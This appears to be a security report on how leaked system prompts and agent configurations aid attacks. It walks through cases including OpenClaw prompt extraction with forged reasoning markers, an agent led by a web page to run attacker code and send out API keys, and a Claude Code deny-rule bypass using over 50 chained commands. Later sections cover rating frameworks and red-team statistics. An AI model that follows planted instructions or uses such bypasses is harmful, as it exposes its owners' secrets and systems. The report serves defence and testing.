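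OpenClaw scored 2 out of 100 in the scan with Gemini 3 Pro, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of model made a large difference, but even the best score was poor. Valbuena ran the scan with ZeroLeaks, which AI CERTs' *OpenClaw's Two-Point Security Score Sparks Industry Alarm* describes as his own platform. Because he had an interest in a striking result, an independent repeat of the scan would be better evidence.

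The extraction rate is also hard to interpret because OpenClaw's prompt combines public and private text. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, explain that the software builds a new prompt for each session and includes several files from the owner's workspace. The default part of the prompt is in the open-source code, so extracting it reveals nothing new, but the owner's files can include instructions about the owner's work and notes the agent has saved about past conversations. Valbuena warned that anyone who could talk to an OpenClaw agent could obtain these too.

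Nor do the two percentages show that extraction made injection easier.

McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer provide better evidence that knowing the prompt can help attackers. OpenClaw's prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between particular markers. The researchers built a web page that used the same markers to make their planted instructions look like the model's own reasoning. They report that this made the attack more reliable and let them use a simpler injection, but they give no success rates with and without the markers.

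When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent downloaded and ran the attackers' program without asking for approval. The program added instructions to a workspace file that OpenClaw reads every 30 minutes. The agent then regularly checked the attackers' server for new tasks, and for one of these it sent the attackers all of the owner's API keys. The keys were in an unencrypted file, so the attackers obtained them without extracting the prompt. The Decoder advises owners to keep secrets in environment variables rather than in files that go into the prompt. This protects the secrets if the prompt is extracted, but not from an agent that can run any command.

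The source code also showed how OpenClaw marked untrusted content. OpenClaw removed its own markers from incoming text so that an attacker couldn't forge the end of an untrusted section. But it removed only exact matches, and McCauley and colleagues got past the filter with slightly altered markers. Someone who had read the code could see at once which alterations the filter would miss.

Disclosure can also help an attacker identify vulnerable targets. McCauley and colleagues found more than 17,000 OpenClaw gateways reachable from the internet. The names of the files each web interface loaded revealed roughly which version it was running. About a third were running versions older than the patch for a serious flaw, in which a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer.

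MITRE (2026), the non-profit that maintains the vulnerability catalogue, examined four OpenClaw cases, including the HiddenLayer attack. In another, a researcher found hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet, read credentials for connected services from the configuration file, and used the chat to gain full control inside the software's container. The other two, a malicious add-on and the one-click flaw, did not require the attacker to extract a victim's prompt.

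OpenClaw's developers quickly patched the one-click flaw and also fixed an error that had let some internet traffic bypass the login. The wider weaknesses came from the design. McCauley and colleagues recommend three measures that would work even if the default prompt stayed public: approval for tool calls, restrictions on what commands can reach, and a system prompt that the agent cannot rewrite.

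### The Claude Code source leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The release included a source map, a debugging file that can be used to turn compressed code back into readable source. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) puts the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it covered the agent's architecture, its tool integrations and the logic that runs its actions. The leak did not include the model's weights, and Anthropic said that no customer data or credentials were exposed.

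Within days of the leak, the security company Adversa AI disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code enforced its permissions. *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the researchers found the flaw by examining the leaked source. This is the clearest known link between a disclosure of an agent's internals and an exploit, although the exploit was the researchers' own demonstration.

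Claude Code users can write deny rules to block particular commands. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) explains that the software checked each part of a command only if there were 50 parts or fewer. For longer commands, it skipped the checks and asked the user whether to proceed. According to a comment in the code, this was because people don't normally write commands that long. An attacker could plant a long list of build steps in a project's instruction file, with a forbidden command after the fiftieth.

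Adversa AI tested this with a rule against `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet. Claude Code refused to run `curl` alone, but when 50 commands that did nothing came before it, Claude Code asked the user to approve the whole sequence. Adversa AI calls the bypass silent, which is only partly right, because the request did not mention the deny rule but the user still had to approve it. Adversa AI warns that automated systems may approve such requests with nobody watching.

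SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) quotes Adversa AI as saying that Claude refused some obviously malicious commands in testing. These refusals provided a second line of defence, but a better-disguised command might get through.

The leak made the flaw easier to find, but it could probably have been found without the leak. Adversa AI's own test produced a message that the command had 51 parts, too many to check individually. Anyone who tried a long enough command could have seen that message and investigated. People could also decompile the installed package before the leak, although the original code, with its comments, was much easier to read.

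Anthropic appears to have fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, two versions after the one that leaked. Adversa AI reported the apparent fix on 4 April, four days after the leak. It preferred a fix that checks every part of a command against the deny rules before applying any limit to the slower checks. Once the software does this, knowing the old limit of 50 no longer helps an attacker.

The leaked Claude Code source is hard to withdraw because people reconstructed and shared it within hours, according to SecurityWeek. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that the code was not a "foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but did give meaningful insight into how the tool handles inputs and permissions. She also warned that criminals could use it to build convincing copies of Claude Code that install malware. Such copies would exploit users' trust in the product and would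 work even if the original had no flaws.

An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source code in February 2025. Nolan reports that this earlier leak showed how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems.

### What a patch reveals

Vendors also disclose information when they fix a flaw. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents that respond automatically to pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* gives his July 2026 account.

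Meged's attack began with a bug report that looked ordinary but contained commands. The agent ran them and posted their output in the public discussion, which exposed secrets. The harness had approved the commands because they only read data, and it published their output by default. Each decision looked reasonable alone, and the leak resulted from the combination.

Meged reported several such flaws in the default setup Anthropic used for Claude Code's own repository. Anthropic patched each one and paid him a bounty. Every patch changed what the harness treated as safe, and Meged said this "told us exactly where to look next". By the last round he was recovering secrets without making the agent contact his server, write a file or leave a log entry.

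The account shows that patches guided Meged's search, but not that he needed them. He already knew the general weakness, which was that later stages of the pipeline accepted earlier safety decisions without checking whether they still applied. He found related problems in Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which suggests that knowing this weakness helped him more than the details of any one patch. A less experienced attacker might depend more on the patches.

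A vendor could hardly avoid this kind of disclosure, because withholding a patch would leave users open to the original attack. Meged recommends that each stage check data again before using it. In his example, the harness would check whether a command's output was safe to publish, even if the command was safe to run. This change would block a whole family of attacks, so an attacker who studied the patch would learn much less about where to attack next.

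### A staged attack on a travel agent

Vendors sometimes illustrate these attacks with invented systems. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an attack on Varda, a fictional AI travel agent that Amit's employer, Akamai, uses as an example. The attacker first learns Varda's booking rule, its tool names and the format of a payment receipt, then types a fake receipt into the chat. Varda books a flight that nobody has paid for.

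The story shows how the steps of an attack could combine, but not how common the weakness is, because Akamai chose the design. Varda's booking service accepts any payment number that looks right without checking it against the payment records. With that check, the attack would fail even if the attacker knew every rule and tool name. Amit recommends adding the check, along with an Akamai product that detects such attacks.

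The demonstration also does not show that the reconnaissance was necessary. Amit describes one successful sequence and gives no success rate. He does not report whether Varda would also have accepted an unsupported claim of payment or a receipt in the wrong format. If Varda had accepted those too, the details the attacker collected would have added nothing.

### Attacks that case reports miss

Nearly all these cases come from researchers who wanted to publish. Criminals have no reason to explain how they prepared, and a company that discovers a theft may not announce it. The company may not know that its agent disclosed information beforehand, since questions about what an agent can do look like ordinary customer enquiries. In the ServiceNow attack, the agents used permissions they already had, so each action could look like normal work. No criminal attack is confirmed to have begun with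 an extracted prompt, but this is only weak evidence that none has.

The published cases may also make disclosure seem more important than it is. The researcher at Embrace The Red always reads the system prompt first when examining a new system, so the prompt will appear in the resulting reports whether or not the attack required it. Someone who found the same flaw by asking the agent to open a web page would have less to report about leaked instructions.

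Some real attacks needed no private information. McCauley and colleagues report that people published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw that directed it to install a password-stealing program. The attackers needed to know only that OpenClaw installs add-ons and follows the instructions in them, as it is designed to do. Similarly, MITRE classes the compromise of OpenClaw through third-party add-ons as "realized", meaning that it has happened outside research, but the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration only as "demonstrated".

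Companies that run agents could collect better evidence from their own logs. After an attack on the bank's agent, for example, investigators could check whether the same person had earlier asked about its tools or refund rules, and whether the attack used any detail from the answers. They could then repeat the attack on a copy of the agent with that detail removed. If it still worked, the disclosure had not been necessary.

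## How testers and vendors rate disclosure

Published frameworks differ on whether a leaked system prompt is a finding in itself or only a step towards an attack, and so do vendors. The distinction affects how a security tester reports extracting the system prompt of the bank's agent. If the leak is a finding, the tester gives it a severity rating and the bank has to fix it. Otherwise, the tester works out what the text makes possible and rates that instead.

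### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It assigns each technique to one or more of 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages, from reconnaissance to impact.

MITRE lists reading a system prompt under two of these tactics. *Extract LLM System Prompt*, from October 2023, classes it as exfiltration, or stealing data, and describes attackers stealing the prompt for its value as intellectual property. A tester who uses this entry can report the theft as a complete finding. *Discover LLM System Information*, from March 2025, classes it as discovery, in which an attacker learns about a system before deciding what to do. Here the attacker reads the prompt to understand the system's capabilities and write better malicious prompts.

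An attacker could send the same messages and get the same text in both cases, so only the purpose differs. A tester has no criminal purpose that would distinguish the two cases, so they could reasonably record both.

MITRE also labels each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", according to how well established it is. It labels prompt extraction "feasible" when classed as exfiltration but "demonstrated" when classed as discovery. The "feasible" label looks out of date, since Yang and colleagues extracted prompts from more than 1,000 deployed applications. The labels don't measure severity, because attackers could use a technique every day without doing much harm.

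MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists separate entries for agents, added in autumn 2025. One of MITRE's entries, *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, gives "What tools do you have access to?" as an example of a question an attacker might ask, and describes the answer as useful for targeting. Its subdivisions cover the agent's data sources, its tools, the events that activate it, and call chains (paths through the software from a user's input to a function that can run commands).

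The events that activate an agent are easy to overlook. If a bank's fraud agent starts whenever a disputed charge arrives, a customer who learns this can start it by filing a dispute, even without access to its chat.

MITRE puts credentials in a separate category, credential access, because a working key lets an attacker into another system directly. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* describes attackers who obtain publicly accessible configuration files, then study the agent's design or collect any secrets inside. A single such file for the bank's agent could contain the prompt, the tool list and the email key, and the tester could record each as a separate entry.

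MITRE's case studies divide attacks into ordered steps, and not all of them include discovery. In a case involving Google's Gemini, researchers began by probing how it selected and ran its agents. MITRE lists no discovery step among the 11 steps of an attack on Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena, that ended with researchers able to take over a support employee's session.

The six steps of an attack on an agent built with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source agent framework, also don't include a discovery step. The researchers got the agent to pass a specially written value to its search tool, which had a flaw that made it run the value as code. They must have known about the flaw, and could have found it in the public source code. Attackers may therefore know about a system even when their attack has no discovery step.

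### NIST and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective: disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy or enabling misuse. It lists extracting the system prompt as an attack on privacy and manipulating an agent's tools as an attack on integrity.

An attacker who extracts the bank's prompt has therefore achieved an objective, even if no false refund follows. NIST's idea of privacy includes proprietary information about the system, so the leak counts as a privacy compromise even if it exposes no customer data.

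NIST also classifies attackers by how much they know, from black-box through gray-box to white-box. The scale is a poor fit for an attacker who has learned the parameters of the `issue_refund` tool, because NIST uses "white-box" in the older sense, which includes knowledge of the model's weights. A leaked prompt could still count as a move along the scale, which would record its value for a later attack. When NIST observes that attackers who know more can extract more, it is discussing training data.

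OWASP published a separate list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists the ten titles, none of which mentions disclosure. The first three are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privileges. OWASP's announcement (2025) connects leaked credentials with the third because they let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. A tester using this list would probably have to link the bank's leaked prompt to one of the ten risks before reporting it.

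The leak fits more easily into the list for LLM applications, where it qualifies on its own as hidden context exposure, the eighth-ranked category. If the prompt contains a key or a customer's details, the tester could instead report sensitive information disclosure, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* ranks second. These rankings apply to whole categories, so they don't determine how serious the leak is for the bank.

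| Framework | Entry | What the tester needs from the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Extract LLM System Prompt | The prompt |
| MITRE | Discover LLM System Information | The prompt, or details such as markers and function names |
| MITRE | Discover AI Agent Configuration | The tool list, data sources, activation events or call chains |
| MITRE | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | The email key |
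| NIST | Information extraction | The prompt |
| OWASP, LLM list | Hidden Context Exposure | The prompt or other hidden context |
| OWASP, agentic list | No entry named for disclosure | A harm such as a misused tool or privilege |

OWASP says its 2026 guide to LLM risks also maps those risks to the MITRE and NIST frameworks and to its own list of agentic risks. A tester can use the mapping to translate one label into another, but the bank still needs to know how urgently to act.

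### How vendors responded to reports

Yang and colleagues reported the leaks to all six platforms they surveyed, and all six acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties. OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance and Tencent assigned no formal severity rating.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the second group's position with OpenAI's public policy, which excludes model safety issues from its bug bounty programme because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The quote refers to model safety issues in general, so applying it to prompt leaks is the researchers' interpretation.

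The policy's reasoning is based on how easy a problem is to repair, but a problem that is hard to repair can still be serious. The reasoning applies fairly well to prompt extraction, since no patch reliably stops a model from repeating its instructions, but poorly to a leaked credential, because the developer can revoke a key within minutes.

Each of the six platforms received reports about its own applications, so they were rating different leaks. The published results hide the platforms' names, so readers can't check whether applications on Alibaba and Baidu exposed more secrets than the others. A platform may also consider a leak less harmful than the developers who use the platform do. The mapping key leaked by the travel-planning application, for example, belonged to the developer, who might have had to pay for any misuse.

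The researcher rizi85 and Bugcrowd, which manages the vulnerability disclosure programme of the AI search service Perplexity, disagreed about what counts as a security boundary. In *System prompt exfiltration of Perplexity AI agent via Tool Abuse*, rizi85 found that Perplexity's agent readily revealed its tools and their parameters. The agent would also use them for unrelated jobs, such as reading `/etc/passwd` in its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Bugcrowd rejected the report on tool misuse. By rizi85's account, it regarded the behaviour as a feature and was concerned only with escapes from the sandbox.

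Only the researcher's side is public, but the reported position is defensible for that file. On a modern Linux system, `/etc/passwd` normally lists account names and settings but not passwords. If the sandbox contains nothing belonging to other people, reading the file does little harm.

The position is weaker for attacks that don't need to leave the sandbox. A planted instruction might make an agent send a user's private data through a tool it is allowed to use, even though the sandbox works as designed. The researcher also complains that companies reward reports of missing HSTS headers, which tell browsers to use only encrypted connections. A missing header doesn't give an attacker access by itself either, so companies that accept these reports already count some weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

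The researcher later also extracted Perplexity's system prompt, but does not describe reporting it. The rejection therefore shows how the programme treated tool misuse, and the programme might have treated a leaked prompt differently. ServiceNow likewise told AppOmni that its agents were working as intended.

Developers also rate disclosure in their own threat models. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the assistant's security documentation, covers an attacker who asks the agent what tools it has. The developers list no specific mitigation and rate the remaining risk as low. The low rating makes sense because OpenClaw is open source and anyone can look up its standard tools, though an owner may have added private ones. The developers label the threat with MITRE's code for access to a model through its interface, even though MITRE's entry on agent configuration describes almost the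 same question.

### How one judgement changes a severity score

Vendors can apply the same scoring method and still disagree. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard way to score software flaws from 0 to 10. Suppose anyone on the internet can easily extract a prompt without logging in, and the leak affects nothing except confidentiality. Under version 3.1, the base score is

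$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 + 6.42\,C \approx 3.89 + 6.42\,C$$

rounded up to one decimal place. The first part measures how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. $C$ measures the loss of confidentiality and has three possible values, one of which sets the whole score to zero.

| Judgement about the leaked text | $C$ | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not confidential | 0 | 0 | None |
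| Restricted, but with no direct, serious impact | 0.22 | 5.3 | Medium |
| Directly and seriously harmful, such as an administrator's password | 0.56 | 7.5 | High |

A vendor that follows OWASP in not treating the prompt as a secret could justify scoring a leak at zero, while one that regards its prompt as a trade secret would score the same leak at 5.3. If the attacker first had to log in as an ordinary customer, the higher score would fall to 4.3, which is still medium. Yang and colleagues do not report how Alibaba and Baidu reached their ratings, but under this calculation a leak can be rated medium without evidence of a later attack.

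The formula also doesn't measure how much the text would help with a different attack. It could give the same score, 5.3, to a prompt that contains only a name and a tone of voice and to one that explains how to call `issue_refund`, so the bank needs to examine what the prompt contains.

### Assessing the bank's agent item by item

The following assessment is a synthesis, not a published standard. For each disclosed item, the tester asks three questions:

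- Does the item grant access by itself? This follows MITRE's separation of credentials from other configuration details.
- Could an ordinary user infer it? OWASP argues that attackers can work out many hidden rules by using the application.
- Does the control still hold if the attacker knows about it? This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to one control at a time.

The table compares two versions of the bank's agent. In the first, only the system prompt limits what the agent does. In the second, ordinary software checks every request, and each component has only the permissions it needs.

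| Disclosed item | Access by itself? | Could a customer infer it? | Does the control hold with prompt rules only? | Does it hold with external enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider's key | Yes | No | No | The key stays in the harness, so the prompt can't reveal it |
| $50 refund limit | No | Yes, by making a few claims | No, the agent may agree to pay more | Yes for a single refund, but small false claims need a further limit |
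| Parameters of `issue_refund` | No | Partly, by asking the agent | No, the agent may supply another person's account number | Yes, if the service checks the login and the original charge |
| Fraud agent's address | No | Probably not | No, if the fraud agent answers anyone | Yes, if it accepts requests only from the support agent |
| Refusal list | No | Partly, by trial and error | No, an attacker can reword a request | Only for actions that software can check |

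The email key is a finding in itself. The tester should ask the bank to revoke it immediately, then find out whether anyone has used it. The bank should keep the replacement in the harness and restrict what it can do, in case it leaks some other way. A key that can only send refund notices to registered customers is much less useful to a thief than one that can send any message to anyone.

The rating for a leaked refund limit depends on whether the refund service enforces it. If the service would pay $500 whenever the agent requested it, the serious finding is the missing check, and the leaked rule is only a clue to it. If the service enforces the limit and allows two automatic refunds per customer per month, a fraudster who knows both rules can take at most $100 a month from each account, and the bank can decide whether to accept that loss.

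Permissions matter most for `lookup_account`. Knowing its parameters helps an attacker little if the tool runs with the logged-in customer's own permissions, but a great deal if it runs with a staff member's access to every account. In AppOmni's attack, ServiceNow's agents ran with an administrator's access.

For poisoned models, NIST similarly suggests that developers treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application to limit the damage from outputs an attacker controls. The same precautions are needed when a customer persuades the model to make a bad request, since the refund service can't distinguish that request from one caused by poisoning.

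The refusal list is the hardest item to rate because ordinary software can't enforce rules that depend on judging a customer's motives. To answer the third question, the tester has to try attacks with and without the information, because inspecting the design isn't enough.

The second question also needs care, because an attacker may be able to infer something only through repeated attempts that risk detection. Finding the refund limit by trial takes several claims, each of which might alert the bank. The tester should record roughly how many attempts an outsider would need. The case for a low rating is much stronger if an outsider could infer the information from three ordinary questions than if it would take 300 claims.

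Rating each item separately can miss dangerous combinations. For example, the prompt might reveal that the reason code `FR-7` means "approved by the fraud team", while a tool description reveals that refunds with this code skip human review. Either fact looks minor on its own, but an attacker who knows both could try to get the support agent to use `FR-7` for a claim that the fraud team has never seen. The tester should ask the same questions about any group of items that an attacker might use together. Here, the refund service should check the fraud team's decision, so that the code alone isn't enough to skip review.

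### Testing with two teams

The bank can measure how much disclosure helps attackers by running the fair comparison described earlier on a copy of its own agent. One team receives the system prompt and tool descriptions, and the other sees only what a customer sees. This procedure is also a synthesis.

Suppose the uninformed team obtains undeserved refunds in 6 of 200 attempts and the informed team in 14 of 200. These invented results give success rates $p_1$ of 3% and $p_2$ of 7%, so the uplift is four percentage points. With $n$ independent attempts per team, an approximate 95% interval for the uplift is

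$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

| Attempts per team | Successes without the configuration | Successes with it | Uplift in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 14 | 4 | −0.3 to 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 70 | 4 | 2.1 to 5.9 |

After 200 attempts each, the informed team has more than twice as many successes, but the results are compatible both with no uplift and with an uplift of eight percentage points, about what Zang and colleagues measured for real tool descriptions. The bank would be wrong to conclude from the smaller test that disclosure is harmless. If the true success rates are 3% and 7%, a test with 200 attempts per team has only about a 45% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 460 attempts per team.

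Matching the attempts can make a smaller test more informative. The bank could write 200 scenarios, each with a particular customer, charge and goal, and have both teams attempt every one. Suppose both teams succeed in four scenarios, only the informed team in ten, and only the uninformed team in two. The totals are still 14 and 6, but the analysis can now use the scenarios where the results differed. If $b$ is the number that only the informed team won and $c$ the number that only the uninformed team won, the interval is

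$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 10$, $c = 2$ and $n = 200$, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points, which excludes zero. Matching narrows the interval because both teams tended to succeed in the same scenarios. If they had never succeeded in the same one, the interval would be about as wide as before. The counts are small, so the bank should treat an interval this close to zero as a reason to test further.

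Repeated attempts by one person cause the opposite problem. A tester who finds a good wording will use it again, so 20 attempts by one tester contain less information than single attempts by 20 testers. If each person makes $m$ attempts and the correlation between one person's results is $\rho$, statisticians estimate the effective number of independent attempts as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

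If ten testers make 20 attempts each and the correlation between attempts by the same tester is 0.1, their 200 attempts provide only about as much information as 69 independent ones. The bank would do better to recruit more testers and give each fewer attempts. Automated attackers can easily make many attempts, but a thousand runs of the same program also tend to use similar attacks.

The uplift still has to be converted into a rating, and this depends on how much each successful attack costs. With an uplift $u$, $N$ attempts and an average loss $L$ per success, disclosure adds an expected loss of

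$$u \times N \times L$$

If disclosure raises the success rate of attacks by four percentage points, 1,000 attempts produce 40 more successes. These add $2,000 in losses if the refund service limits each payment to $50, or $20,000 if the limit appears only in the prompt and a successful attacker gets $500 on average.

The table gives the total expected loss from 1,000 attempts, assuming that enforcing the limit changes the size of the payments but not how often attacks succeed.

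| | Prompt secret (3% succeed) | Prompt disclosed (7% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt states the limit | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| The refund service enforces the limit | $1,500 | $3,500 |

On these invented figures, the bank loses far less with an enforced limit and a public prompt than with a secret prompt and no enforcement, so it should rate the missing check higher than the leak. Once the check is in place, keeping the prompt secret would save another $2,000, so the leak could still deserve a low rating of its own.

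After making the change, the bank should repeat the test with the informed team, because its attacks are harder to withstand. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). An attacker who can make tens of thousands of attempts might still get through, so the bank would also need to limit attempts or find the remaining weakness in the refund service's code.
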